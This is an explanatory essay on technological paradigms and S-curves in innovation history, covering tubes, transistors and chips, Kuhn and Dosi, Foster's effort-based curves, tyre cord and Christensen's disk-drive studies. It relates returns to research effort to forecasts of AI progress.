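# Technological paradigms and successive S-curves in the history of innovation

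## The pattern of rising, falling and renewed returns

Historians and economists of innovation often describe technical progress as a succession of approaches, usually called paradigms. A paradigm is a shared model of which problems to work on, by what principles and with what materials or methods. Performance within one paradigm tends to follow an S-curve. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as the same amount of work yields less and less improvement. Eventually another paradigm, based on a different principle, takes over the job and the cycle begins again.

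The pattern matters for artificial intelligence because forecasts of AI progress depend on the returns to research effort, meaning the improvement gained from one more unit of research. If today's returns persist, the recent trend is a fair guide to future progress. If returns fall, a forecast that extends the trend will be too high. If a new method resets them, the old trend is a poor guide, and the forecast could be too high or too low.

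### From tubes to chips

A vacuum tube controls a current of electrons inside an evacuated glass bulb. Invention & Technology's *Sic Transit Transistor* dates the tube's rise from 1906, when the American inventor Lee de Forest found that adding a third electrode made it a powerful amplifier. Over the next four decades, engineers added more electrodes and designed better circuits for the tubes, and by 1933 the industry had hundreds of types.

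Tubes became a problem when people wanted to use many at once. In his Nobel lecture, *Turning Potential into Realities*, Kilby (2000) reported that a naval destroyer had 60 tubes in 1937, while the destroyers of 1952 had more than 3,200. ENIAC, the electronic computer of 1946, had over 17,000, weighed 60,000 pounds and drew 174 kilowatts. Engineers could picture larger machines, but tubes would have made them too hot, too heavy and too unreliable to run. The evidence for this flattening is engineers' judgement about what they could no longer build, as neither account contains a measured curve that levels off.

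Bell Labs produced the transistor at the end of 1947. It used a piece of semiconductor crystal to do the job of a vacuum tube, but at first it worked badly. *The Transistor, Part 3* (2018), a history of the device, reports that early transistors were noisy, had low power and a narrow frequency band, failed in heat, cold and damp, and cost about eight times as much as a typical tube. By 1955 manufacturers had made fewer than four million transistors in total, while American factories made that many tubes every two working days, according to Invention & Technology.

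Meanwhile the transistor was improving quickly. In 1951 Bell announced one grown from a single pure crystal, which was far less noisy than the original and used a millionth of the power of a tube. Texas Instruments had a silicon version working in 1954, and a year later Bell found a way to treat a whole slab of silicon at once and then slice it into transistors. A silicon transistor sold for $23.95 in 1954, and *History of Computer Communications* records that Texas Instruments reached its target price of $2.50 in 1963.

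Cheaper and better transistors did little to solve the problem of connecting them. Large computers of the late 1950s had as many as 200,000 components, which workers had to solder together by hand. The Los Angeles Times (2000) explained that this raised costs, delayed production and added many places where a machine could fail. Engineers called this problem the "tyranny of numbers".

In 1958 Kilby answered with the integrated circuit, in which all the parts are made from one piece of semiconductor. It too began poorly. Fewer than one in ten of the transistors then coming off production lines worked, so critics expected hardly any complete circuits to work. They also objected that the best resistors were not made of semiconductors. Kilby granted that such arguments were hard to counter because they were "basically true". The circuits were still used in the Apollo moon programme and the Minuteman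 missile, and the number of components on a chip rose from a dozen to 10,000 by 1970 and more than a hundred million by 2000.

A successor is a technology or method that takes over the function of an earlier one but works on a different principle, as the transistor did when it replaced the vacuum tube. The crossover is when the successor's performance first exceeds that of the technology it replaces, and its date depends on the measure used. The transistor had no filament to heat, so it used less power than a tube from the start, but it matched the best tubes on noise only in 1951. In 1953 it still cost about five times as much as a comparable tube, yet hearing-aid makers switched almost at once because the savings on batteries repaid the difference in about a year.

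### Three accounts, three vertical axes

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, popularized the word "paradigm" with *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). If his account were drawn as a curve, the vertical axis would show the problems a scientific community has solved, by its own standards. *Technological Paradigms and the Measurement of Innovation* summarizes his philosophy as the claim that progress happens only through successive, abrupt paradigm shifts. This summary omits the long periods of ordinary puzzle-solving that Kuhn described between shifts, and an S-curve, if there is one, lies in those periods.

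In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, the economist Giovanni Dosi (1982) applied the idea to engineering. He treated a technological paradigm as an outlook, a set of procedures, a definition of the relevant problems and the specific knowledge for solving them. A technological trajectory is the direction that improvement takes while engineers work within one paradigm, as when chip makers keep pushing towards smaller and denser circuits. A direction has no obvious height on an S-curve, and since each paradigm in Dosi's account defines progress in its own way, heights before and after a change of paradigm may not even be comparable. Dosi called the parallel with science impressionistic, and according to a summary of his paper, the STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, he offered no mathematical model for predicting which paradigm will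 emerge.

In 1986 Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, plotted the S-curve with a product's performance on the vertical axis and the research and development effort behind it on the horizontal axis. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) describes his curve as a flat early stretch in which firms mostly learn and fail, a steep one in which they exploit what they have learnt, and a tapering-off as the technology nears physical or architectural limits. Utterback, in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, attributes part of the tapering to the fact that a firm's past performance becomes harder to beat once it has introduced the obvious improvements.

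Problems solved, direction of work and performance per unit of effort are different things, so evidence for one account is not necessarily evidence for another. If the cord inside a car tyre, one of the products Foster examined, approaches the strength limit of its fibre, that supports Foster's account. It does not show that polymer chemists are running out of problems, which is the evidence a Kuhnian would look for. Rapid improvement also need not depend on much new science. The integrated circuit gave electronics decades of steep reductions in cost and size, but Kilby told the Los Angeles Times that it "didn't have much new physics in it".

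### The logistic curve

The commonest formula for an S-curve is the logistic curve:

P = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here P is performance at time t, and K is the ceiling that performance approaches. The growth rate r sets how steep the climb is, and t0 is the midpoint, when performance reaches half of K. On a logistic curve, the midpoint is also the inflection point, where absolute gains stop growing and start to shrink.

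If performance follows a logistic S-curve with a ceiling of 100, a growth rate of 0.5 per year and a midpoint in year 10, it starts at 0.7 and reaches only 1.8 in year 2. It then rises to 12 in year 6, 27 in year 8, 50 in year 10, 73 in year 12, 88 in year 14 and 99 in year 20. Performance gains 23 points in the two years before the midpoint and another 23 in the two years after it, but only about one point over the first two years and one over the last two.

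The proportional growth rate, r(1 − P/K), is highest at the start and falls from then on. In the example, performance grows by about 169 percent in the first two years, 86 percent in the two years before the midpoint and 1 percent in the last two. Throughout the first decade, then, gains rise when measured in points but fall when measured in percentages. Two people looking at the same data can disagree about whether a technology is slowing down simply because they use different measures.

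### Time or effort on the horizontal axis

The formula above describes change over time, while Foster's curve is plotted against effort. The two curves have the same shape only if effort is applied at a steady rate, which rarely happens.

In a hypothetical technology, every doubling of cumulative research effort adds 10 points of performance, so returns to effort diminish steadily. If cumulative effort starts at one unit and doubles every two years, performance rises in a straight line over time, by 10 points every two years, even though the first 10 points take one unit of effort and the fifth 10 take sixteen. If annual effort then levels off in year 10 at eight units, its average over the previous two years, the next 10 points take four years and the 10 after that take eight. Performance plotted against time bends sharply in year 10, although the curve against effort stays smooth.

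A regime is a period during which the relation between research effort and progress stays roughly the same. The whole of this imaginary history, including the bend, is a single regime. In the reverse case, progress over time can level off simply because researchers leave, even though returns per unit of effort stay constant.

Effort changed often in the history of electronics, and a graph of performance against time would hide those changes. By 1953 the American armed services were paying for half of Bell's transistor research. Kilby recalled that once engineers accepted the integrated circuit, hundreds and later thousands of the best went to work on it. Some of the chip's rapid improvement must therefore reflect increased effort, though his lecture gives no way of telling how much. The kind of effort also varies. Gans and colleagues argue that firms working on the same emerging technology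 can trace different curves, depending on how long each one explores before exploiting what it knows.

The same difficulty arises in measuring AI progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its best-known chart plots time horizon against model release date. A steady trend on such a chart could reflect either constant returns to research or falling returns offset by growing budgets.

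### One paradigm or many

So far, tubes, transistors and integrated circuits have been counted as three paradigms, but other counts are just as defensible. The problem of level is that the same history can contain one paradigm or half a dozen, depending on how finely it is divided.

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gathered price and performance data on 253 computing devices and sorted them into seven technologies, from manual arithmetic through relays and tubes to the microprocessor. His statistics suggest far fewer divisions than these seven. The best estimate for the main break in the trend is 1944. Before then, gains were around 3 percent a year, much like those in the rest of the economy. Afterward, the cost of a computation fell at about 45 percent a year in logarithmic terms. The decline slowed to about 22 percent a year in the decade from 1975,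 then accelerated to 74 percent in the decade after 1985. The figures show no break when transistor computers arrived in 1956, and the slowest decade began a few years after the first microprocessor. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. His series plots change over time, so the breaks in it need not be changes of regime.

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* groups technologies even more broadly, combining mechanical calculators, tube computers, transistor computers and integrated-circuit computers into one long series. At the other extreme, *The Transistor, Part 3* treats the transistor as a string of reinventions. The 1948 device differs from the one in a modern computer in material, structure and operating principle. Between 1947 and 1960, the original design gave way to the grown junction, the alloy junction, silicon, diffusion, the planar process and the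 field-effect transistor. The same pattern appears at this smaller scale, with a silicon transistor costing nearly seven times as much as a germanium one in 1954.

Even people who agree on the number of paradigms can put the boundaries between them in different places. Invention & Technology describes the single transistor as the last stage of an older tradition, in which engineers built circuits from individual components. On that reading, the main break in electronics came with the integrated circuit, and the transistor's earlier replacement of the tube only swapped one component for another.

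More data would not settle the matter, because technologies are parts of other technologies. Utterback observes that what one firm regards as a new product is part of its customer's production process. The planar process gave transistor makers a new manufacturing method, computer designers a cheaper component, and computer buyers a faster machine of the kind they already had.

Forecasts depend heavily on the level at which paradigms are counted. The hazard rate of a regime is the probability per year that it ends, given that it has lasted until now. If each change of design also changed the returns to research, someone who counts six replacements in the thirteen years to 1960 would estimate a hazard rate of nearly one half per year. Someone who treats the transistor as a single paradigm finds no replacement in almost eighty years. AI researchers face the same choice when they decide whether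 neural networks are one paradigm or whether each new architecture and training method begins another. The natural unit for forecasting progress is the regime, because a change of design, however radical, does not alter the forecast if it leaves the returns unchanged.

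## Kuhn and Dosi on how paradigms direct research

Whether a change of design alters the returns to research depends partly on whether it changes what researchers work on. Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of how a scientific community decides what to work on, and twenty years later Giovanni Dosi adapted it to engineering. Neither tried to measure returns, so their accounts support the S-curve less directly than people who use the word "paradigm" often assume.

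### Kuhn's cycle

Kuhn spent the academic year 1958–59 among social scientists and was struck by their open disagreements about which problems and methods were legitimate. Astronomers, physicists and chemists rarely argued about such things, though he doubted they had firmer answers. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) traced the difference to paradigms, which he defined as achievements that a whole field recognises and that for a time supply "model problems and solutions to a community of practitioners". A science with a paradigm goes through normal science, anomaly, crisis and revolution, then returns to normal science under a new paradigm. The replacement of phlogiston by oxygen in eighteenth-century chemistry shows each stage.

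For most of that century, chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they believed all combustible bodies contain and release when they burn. Heating a metal in air turns it into a powder called a calx, and heating the calx with charcoal restores the metal. The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl reasoned that the metal loses phlogiston in the first step and regains it from the charcoal in the second. Chemists could thus treat burning, rusting and smelting as versions of one process. Kuhn called a solved problem of this kind, which students learn and then imitate, an exemplar.

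Normal science extends the exemplar to new cases. Kuhn compared it to puzzle-solving because researchers assume a solution exists and blame themselves, not the paradigm, when they fail to find it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the paradigm supplies the puzzles and the tools for solving them. Phlogiston chemists, for example, asked why a candle goes out in a closed jar, and answered that the air had taken up all the phlogiston it could hold. When Henry Cavendish collected a flammable gas from metals dissolving in acid in 1766, he took it for phlogiston escaping from the metal.

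An anomaly is a result that violates expectations. Phlogiston theory implied that a metal should get lighter when it loses phlogiston, yet its calx weighs more. Some chemists had known this since the seventeenth century, but few thought it serious while their science dealt mainly with qualities such as colour and acidity. It became harder to ignore once they began collecting gases and weighing everything that went into and came out of a reaction. In 1772 Antoine Lavoisier found that sulphur and phosphorus also gain weight when they burn.

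A crisis follows when researchers repeatedly fail to fit an anomaly into the paradigm and lose confidence in the paradigm. Some chemists proposed that phlogiston had negative weight, and others that particles of fire entered the metal as the phlogiston left. Kuhn judged that by the early 1770s there were nearly as many versions of the theory as there were chemists working on gases. Pressure from outside a science can also intensify a crisis. Kuhn's example was the need for a better calendar, which gave astronomers in Copernicus's time a practical reason to care about anomalies they might otherwise have tolerated.

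The revolution in chemistry took about two decades. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned brightly. He called it dephlogisticated air, meaning air with so little phlogiston that it could absorb much more. By 1777 Lavoisier was treating the same gas as a distinct component of the atmosphere that combines with a body as it burns, which explains the weight gained in burning. He and three colleagues published a new system of chemical names in 1787, and most chemists had adopted the new theory by the late 1790s. Priestley defended phlogiston until he died in 1804.

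Normal science then resumed with different puzzles. Lavoisier believed that every acid contains oxygen, so chemists spent years looking for the oxygen in what is now called hydrochloric acid. Humphry Davy argued correctly in 1810 that it has none.

Kuhn used "When was oxygen discovered?" as an example of a question that becomes harder to answer as historians learn more. Carl Scheele probably isolated the gas before Priestley, but Priestley published first, and Lavoisier was the first to see it as a component of air rather than as air in an unusual state. The beginning of a paradigm is hard to date for the same reason.

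### Comparing science before and after a revolution

Kuhn called successive paradigms incommensurable, meaning that no neutral standard exists for comparing them point by point. Their adherents disagree about which problems matter and what counts as a solution, and they use some of the same words with different meanings. Priestley and Lavoisier could agree on how to prepare the gas now called oxygen and how a candle burned in it, but they had to settle whether phlogiston existed before they could agree on what the gas was.

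A community can also lose solutions it once had. Phlogiston chemists could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. They held that all metals contain phlogiston and ores lack it. Lavoisier's chemistry offered no alternative explanation. The reference article *Thomas Kuhn* credits Heinz Post with coining the term "Kuhn loss" in 1971 for cases where a later science cannot explain something that an earlier one seemed to have explained.

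This makes progress hard to measure, because the result depends on who decides which problems count. Suppose scientists working under an old paradigm have solved 80 problems, and the new paradigm solves 60 of those plus 30 that nobody had thought of as problems. On the old list, the number of solutions falls from 80 to 60. On a combined list, it rises from 80 to 90. But the new community may decide that the 20 lost problems were never real ones and remove them, in which case the number rises from 60 to 90, a gain of one half.

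Kuhn argued that a revolution changes how a scientific community sees its own past, and that its textbooks change accordingly. A student who learns chemistry from a book written after Lavoisier sees a steady accumulation of results because the book omits the questions that chemists dropped.

The overview in PhilPapers' *Thomas Kuhn* traces much of the controversy over Kuhn's book to its apparent implication that scientists have no rational basis for choosing between paradigms. Kuhn answered in a 1969 postscript that later theories are generally better than earlier ones at solving puzzles. This reply allows for long-run progress but includes no unit for plotting it, so nobody can join two scientific S-curves end to end.

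### What Kuhn says about falling returns

For Kuhn, a crisis is a loss of confidence caused by particular anomalies, and he did not claim that output per scientist falls beforehand. Chemists in the 1770s were discovering new gases faster than ever. A field's useful results could also decline for a long time without a crisis, if the remaining problems were tedious but gave no reason to doubt the paradigm. The measurable sign of revolution Kuhn proposed in his preface was a shift in the works researchers cite, which is evidence of a change of direction but not much evidence about productivity.

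Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science, came closer to a theory of diminishing returns in 1970. He described science as a competition between research programmes. Each has a hard core of assumptions that its adherents refuse to give up, and auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when observations conflict with the programme. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if they only fit facts that others have already found.

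When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Observers found Neptune in 1846, close to where the calculations placed it. Some chemists gave phlogiston a negative weight to explain why metals grow heavier when heated in air, but this led to no comparable discovery. If successive adjustments to a theory yielded fewer and fewer confirmed predictions, the running total would level off much like the upper part of an S-curve.

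Lakatos did not divide by the cost of the research, however, and he thought that a degenerating programme could recover. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of the elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Accurate measurements contradicted him for most of a century, and chlorine's weight, at about 35.5, was among the furthest from a whole number. Then physicists discovered isotopes, and chlorine's weight turned out to be an average over atoms of different mass. Decades of poor results would have been a bad reason to conclude that Prout's idea could not recover.

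### Dosi's paradigms and trajectories

Kuhn wrote in his preface that, apart from brief asides, he had said nothing about the role of technological advance. Dosi took up the subject in 1982 because he was dissatisfied with the two usual explanations of technical change. According to the STEPS Centre's summary, he objected that "demand-pull" theories reduce innovation to a choice among existing technologies, while "technology-push" theories leave out economic activity.

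Marsili (1999), in *Technological Regimes*, quotes Dosi's definition of a technological paradigm as "a pattern of solution to selected technological problems", which draws on selected scientific principles and selected material technologies. Dosi repeats "selected" deliberately, because engineers who share a paradigm have already ruled out other problems, principles and materials.

A trajectory is the normal course of problem-solving within those limits. Kupfer (1992), in *Uma Abordagem Neo-Schumpeteriana da Competitividade Industrial*, points out that "normal" here means "following the paradigm's rules" rather than just "common". Engineers move along a trajectory by gradually easing the trade-offs the paradigm presents, such as the one between an aircraft's weight and its range.

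Dosi and Yu (2018), in *Capabilities Accumulation and Development*, count every advance along a technological trajectory as normal progress, however large or fast, and use "radical innovation" only for changes of paradigm. By this definition, the increase from a dozen components on a chip to more than a hundred million was normal progress.

Some trajectories are regular enough to plot. Dosi and Yu report that civil and military aircraft followed two distinct paths, each with log-linear improvement in the trade-offs between power, take-off weight, speed, wing load and range. In microelectronics, they describe exponential improvement in the relationship between chip density, computing speed and cost per bit. Dosi had identified this trend by 1984, and they considered it still intact in 2018. None of these trajectories levels off in their account, and the definition of a trajectory doesn't require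 it to. Predicting that one will level off therefore requires a further argument, for example about a physical limit.

Semiconductors were Dosi's main case, and they show how a new paradigm changes what engineers try to improve. Designers of vacuum tubes worked on heat loss, the quality of the vacuum, size, and reliability over time. According to Dosi and Yu, heat loss mattered relatively less with solid-state components, and miniaturization mattered far more. Engineers thus have their own version of Kuhn loss. The early transistor was a poor substitute for a tube in circuits that needed high power or had to survive heat and damp, which a graph of power consumption alone would not show.

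Dosi explained the choice of paradigm as a two-stage selection. Science and existing know-how make several directions possible. Economic and institutional criteria then narrow them down: what firms hope to sell, what they already know how to do, and what public agencies and armed forces will pay for. The market chooses among the resulting products only after this. Kupfer, who sets out the argument in detail, infers that the market has little power over the direction of technical progress, above all in young industries.

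The early history of the chip fits this account, since military and space programmes were among its first customers. Rockets need small, light electronics, so these buyers rewarded miniaturization before chips had a mass market. The case is less useful as a test of Dosi's theory, because he developed it with semiconductors in mind.

### What a paradigm leaves out

Dosi argued that paradigms have a powerful "exclusion effect". Engineers use them to decide in advance which opportunities to pursue and which to ignore. This is very useful because no laboratory could try every combination of principles and materials, but it also means that nobody learns what the neglected directions would have yielded.

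Part of the exclusion comes from the standards by which engineers judge a design. The complaint of Kilby's critics about semiconductor resistors was decisive when engineers customarily chose the best component for each job. It mattered much less once they began to judge the circuit as a whole, including the labour of connecting it.

Paradigms also direct research through the way engineers learn. In *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, Cimoli and Dosi (1995) describe technological learning as local and cumulative, meaning that people look for improvements close to what they already do and build on earlier experience. Much of their knowledge is also tacit, so they cannot write it down in full. When a firm fails to adopt a better technique, Cimoli and Dosi argue, the reason is often simply that "it does not know how to do it".

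Prices therefore have less influence than textbook economics suggests. In the standard model, a firm that faces higher energy prices switches to a known method that uses less energy. Cimoli and Dosi argue that few such alternatives are ready for use, so the firm has to search for one, and its engineers search along the familiar trajectory. But they add that a lasting change in prices can lead firms to switch to a rival paradigm where one already exists, and over the long term can prompt a search for new ones.

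Paradigms exclude alternatives more strongly in some industries than in others. Marsili compared industries using patents, research spending and surveys of research executives, and concluded that firms have less freedom over the pace and direction of their search in areas rich in technological opportunity. The form of this exclusion also varies. Dosi and Yu note that drug companies share a body of knowledge and methods of search, yet the molecules they develop for the same disease may have quite different structures.

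If a paradigm restricts search in this way, falling returns show only that engineers are running out of opportunities in the directions they have explored. They may have passed over a better direction decades earlier.

### Objections to the concept

Margaret Masterman, a British linguist and philosopher, counted 21 senses of "paradigm" in Kuhn's book. In his postscript Kuhn separated two main ones. A disciplinary matrix is everything a scientific community shares, including its laws, models and values, while an exemplar is a single solved problem within that matrix. The distinction still leaves open how finely to divide a history, because new exemplars appear often and a whole matrix rarely changes.

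Kupfer thinks that Dosi inherited this looseness and added to it by mixing Kuhn's paradigm with Lakatos's research programme, two concepts Kupfer considers irreconcilable. He concludes that the concept of a technological paradigm is most useful when the technology under study is narrow and homogeneous. Dosi and Yu largely follow this advice. They write of a semiconductor paradigm or an internal-combustion paradigm, and distinguish these from the economist Carlota Perez's much broader "techno-economic paradigms", each of which contains many technological paradigms.

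Kupfer's more damaging objection is that the theory cannot account for a change of paradigm. If a paradigm excludes alternatives so effectively, its successor must have emerged through some weakness in that exclusion, which the theory leaves unexplained. One can describe the old paradigm's loss of explanatory power from within, but cannot deduce its replacement. Kupfer accepts that the explanation must include something from outside. One candidate is the lasting price changes that Cimoli and Dosi mention. Another is the historian Edward Constant's "presumptive anomaly", in which science predicts a technology's failure before engineers encounter it.

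It is also doubtful that technology has revolutions in Kuhn's sense. Kuhn thought that two paradigms could coexist peacefully in a mature science only in rare circumstances, but in technology this is ordinary. A designer who needed high power in 1953 could keep buying tubes while makers of hearing aids switched to transistors, and neither had to convert the other. Dosi and Yu concede that clear-cut revolutions do not always occur, because engineers sometimes combine new sources of knowledge with normal progress on an established base. Their example is the convergence of industrial automation with artificial intelligence.

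The later literature relies less on revolution and more on evolution. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, begin with Bernard de Mandeville's 1714 remark that people credit genius for a warship that took many generations of ordinary designers. In their account, many efforts to improve a technology compete at once, and selection later determines which survive. Biological mutation is often assumed to be blind, whereas engineers search with some foresight, though their forecasts do not reliably match the results. Late in his career, Kuhn also adopted what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* calls an evolutionary philosophy of science.

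Cimoli and Dosi predict that regular patterns of technical change will persist under different market conditions and break when the underlying knowledge changes radically. The prediction is circular, and so cannot fail, if an economist recognises a paradigm by the steadiness of its trajectory. To test it, the economist has to identify the change in knowledge separately, for instance by a change of physical principle.

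The move from tubes to transistors easily meets that requirement, yet Nordhaus found no break in the falling cost of computation when transistor computers arrived. A defender of Dosi can reply that the prediction concerns the technical characteristics of components, where priorities did change, and not the price of the service they provide. This is fair, but it makes the concept less useful to a forecaster, since engineers can then change paradigms without visibly changing the trend their customers care about.

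## Foster's S-curve and returns to effort within one technology

Dosi's definition of a trajectory leaves open whether improvement ever levels off. Richard Foster thought it would, and that managers could anticipate this by plotting performance against effort rather than time. He wrote his 1986 book, *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*, largely as a warning to established companies. In a 2008 interview with Consulting Magazine, *Guru Built for Destruction*, he recalled observing in the book that competitive leadership changes during periods of technological discontinuity. A company that keeps investing in an old technology after returns have fallen risks losing its market to a company that has started developing a different one.

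### Why effort pays unevenly

Foster measured cumulative effort in money or working time. He used early artificial hearts as an example, and a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces a chart of them that plots survival time in weeks against cumulative laboratory-years of work.

Early effort adds little to measured performance because much of it goes into work the measure doesn't capture, such as building instruments, finding out which materials fail and ruling out dead ends. For example, the makers of artificial hearts had to learn how to keep blood from clotting on an artificial surface before a better pump could add much to survival.

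Performance climbs steeply once a design works, because engineers can use each experiment to improve it, know which part is holding back the rest, and can apply what they learnt during the unproductive years.

The curve then flattens for either of two reasons. Engineers may have used up the improvements that their existing knowledge made possible, in which case more exploration could revive progress. Or they may be close to a physical limit of the principle they use. A fibre cannot be stronger than the chemical bonds along its molecules, however well the manufacturer aligns them. More research on the same fibre will not raise that limit, though a different fibre may have a higher one.

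Foster also used the slope of the curve to make forecasts. From the rate of improvement per unit of effort in memory chips, he predicted that competitive advantage would pass from chip makers to software companies, and Gans and colleagues report that it did. This is weak evidence that he had found the limit of the technology, because memory chips still had most of their improvement ahead of them when the forecast came true. A chip held about a million bits in 1986 and can hold more than ten billion now.

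### The cord inside a tyre

Tyre cord is the fabric embedded in the rubber that holds a tyre's shape and carries its load. Foster traced its development through cotton, rayon, nylon and polyester. According to the tyre seller Utires, American manufacturers used only cotton until 1938, when they introduced rayon. Nylon was used in military tyres from 1942 and in consumer tyres from 1947. Polyester followed in the 1960s.

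Rayon was still improving when nylon went on sale. Commercial Motor's *New Cord Increases Shock Resistance*, a trade report from the late 1950s, gives a breaking load of 35 pounds for Tyrex, a new rayon cord. Its predecessor, Tenasco, introduced nearly 20 years earlier, broke at 23 pounds. Strength therefore rose 52 percent, or about 2 percent a year. Foster would expect such slow progress near a technology's limit, but modest research spending on a fibre with plenty of room to improve could produce the same figures. We would need the research budgets to tell which explanation is right.

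Research on rayon was apparently still keeping customers more than a decade after nylon reached the public. Commercial Motor reported that nearly all new American cars were believed to have Tyrex rayon in their tyres, and described tests in which those tyres had a 20 percent advantage in tread wear over nylon ones. The report reads much like the manufacturers' publicity, so the margin may be exaggerated.

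Foster's main example of misallocated research money is the next change of fibre, from nylon to polyester. By his account, DuPont kept investing in nylon cord when little improvement was left to make, while its rival Celanese invested in polyester, where each research dollar bought more improvement, and won most of the new market. DuPont already sold polyester for clothing, but it had a successful nylon business, and nylon was still the fibre its engineers knew best how to improve.

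### Rising in points, falling in percentages

The returns that DuPont and Celanese faced are easier to compare with a formula. With effort in place of time, the logistic curve is

P = K / (1 + e^(−a(E − E0)))

Here E is cumulative research effort, E0 is its value at the midpoint, and a takes the place of the growth rate r. The absolute return is the slope of this curve. If u stands for e^(−a(E − E0)), differentiating gives aKu / (1 + u)². Since P/K equals 1 / (1 + u) and 1 − P/K equals u / (1 + u), the slope simplifies to

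dP/dE = aP(1 − P/K)

In the slope, aP(1 − P/K), the factor P makes returns grow with what engineers have already achieved, while 1 − P/K, the share of the ceiling still to be gained, shrinks as performance rises. The slope is largest at P = K/2, where it equals aK/4. Dividing it by P gives the percentage return, a(1 − P/K), which falls from the start, just as the proportional growth rate does over time.

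With a ceiling of 100 and a = 1, the two returns are:

| Performance | Absolute return, in points per unit of effort | Percentage return per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |

These are rates at a single point on the curve. A full unit of effort starting from 10 adds about 13 points, because the return rises along the way.

Foster's claim that returns rise before they fall is therefore true of this curve if gains are measured in points, but not if they are measured in percentages. The better scale depends on what people want from the technology. An extra week of survival is worth about as much to a patient who would otherwise live 20 weeks as to one who would live 10, which is a reason to measure gains in weeks. Someone buying computation usually cares about percentage gains, because halving the price doubles what the same budget will buy.

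Even the choice between plotting a price and plotting its inverse can change the shape of the curve. Gans and colleagues report that the cost of lithium-ion batteries fell by 90 percent between 2010 and 2018. Suppose a battery's price fell by that much, from $1,000 to $100 per kilowatt-hour, in two cuts of $450. On a price chart, progress would look steady. But the storage that $1,000 buys would rise from 1 kilowatt-hour to 1.8 after the first cut and to 10 after the second, so progress would appear to accelerate.

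The percentage scale also gives a stricter test of Foster's explanation for the flat start. If researchers spend their first years learning and failing with little to show for it, percentage returns to effort should start low and then rise. On a logistic curve, percentage returns are highest at the start and then fall, and the curve looks flat early on only because the starting level is so low. A close logistic fit to the early data would therefore be evidence against a long unproductive learning period, although many people would take it as confirmation of Foster's whole account.

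The formula also shows how a company can misallocate research money without making an obvious mistake. Suppose an old fibre scores 90 against a ceiling of 100 and a new one scores 10 against a ceiling of 200, with a = 1 for both. The immediate return is 9 points per unit of effort on the old fibre and 9.5 on the new one. A manager who compares only these returns will see almost no reason to switch, particularly as customers still much prefer the old fibre. Yet four more units of effort would raise the old fibre only to 99.8, while the same effort would raise the new one to 148. The new fibre would overtake the old after about three units.

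This calculation assumes that the manager knows both ceilings. If the new fibre's ceiling were also 100, four units of effort would bring it only to 86, still below where the old fibre started. Foster's advice to move early therefore depends on an accurate estimate of the ceiling, K, which is hard to make from the early part of a curve.

### Steps instead of a single S

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis (2005) tested the common view that a new technology follows an S-shaped path that starts below the old technology's path, crosses it once and finishes above it. They studied 14 technologies in four markets: external lighting, computer memory, display monitors and desktop printers. They found that the evidence for this view was scattered and that some of the definitions were circular. If a technology counts as radical because it overtook its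 rival, then radical technologies overtake their rivals by definition.

Instead, they defined each technology by how it works. A platform innovation relies on a scientific principle distinct from those of existing technologies, as the liquid-crystal display did when it challenged the cathode ray tube. A component innovation uses new parts or materials within the same platform, and a design innovation rearranges the parts or the links between them.

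These definitions would divide the history of tyre cord differently from Foster. All four of his fibres reinforce rubber in much the same way, so replacing one with another is arguably a component innovation within a single platform. Utires also dates an important advance to about 1920, when manufacturers replaced square-woven cotton fabric with cotton cord and tyres became far more durable, although the fibre was the same. An engineer who had plotted the durability of cotton tyres until 1919 might have mistaken a limit of the weave for a limit of cotton itself.

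Sood and Tellis found this kind of path to be typical. Performance in most of the technologies they studied stayed flat for long periods and then improved sharply, forming a series of steps rather than a single S-curve. The paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed several times and sometimes never, rather than just once, so a company can switch to the leading technology and later fall behind again.

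The histories of 14 technologies are enough to refute the idea that every technology follows a single S-curve, but too few to estimate how many do. Three of the four markets are for computer equipment, and technologies competing in the same market influence each other's progress, so the sample amounts to fewer than 14 independent tests. It also leaves out technologies that never reached the market and the laboratory stage of those that did, where much of the early learning Foster described would have taken place.

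Some of the steps may come from how companies release products. If engineers improve a printer by 10 percent a year but their company brings out a new model only every fifth year, a record of products on sale will show no change between models and then a jump of 61 percent, even though progress in the laboratory was steady. This matters less to buyers, who do experience the jump, than to someone trying to infer how productive the research was.

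Sood and Tellis also plotted performance against years. Foster's claim is about effort, so their results do not test it directly. A flat decade on their charts could mean that engineers worked hard without improving the technology, or that hardly anyone was working on it.

### Plateaus that firms bring on themselves

Clayton Christensen, who later wrote *The Innovator's Dilemma*, had already found evidence that some plateaus come from a lack of effort. In the first part of his study *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), he followed components of computer disk drives, including the heads that read and write data. A good measure of progress in a drive is how much data fits on a given area of disk. For years manufacturers made heads from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic. When engineers came to believe that ferrite was near its limit, companies began developing thin-film heads,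 using methods similar to those for making chips.

Christensen found that the same component technology levelled off at different recording densities in different companies, which would be unlikely if physics alone set the limit. IBM moved to thin-film heads early, while Hitachi and Fujitsu continued with ferrite heads and took them well beyond the density at which IBM had given them up.

Christensen concluded that a forecast of maturity can cause the slowdown it predicts. When managers expect an old technology to reach its limits, they move money and their best engineers to its replacement. The old technology then improves more slowly, which appears to confirm the forecast. The company can't easily discover the mistake because it has stopped the work that would have revealed it, so it takes a rival that kept improving the old technology to show that further progress was possible.

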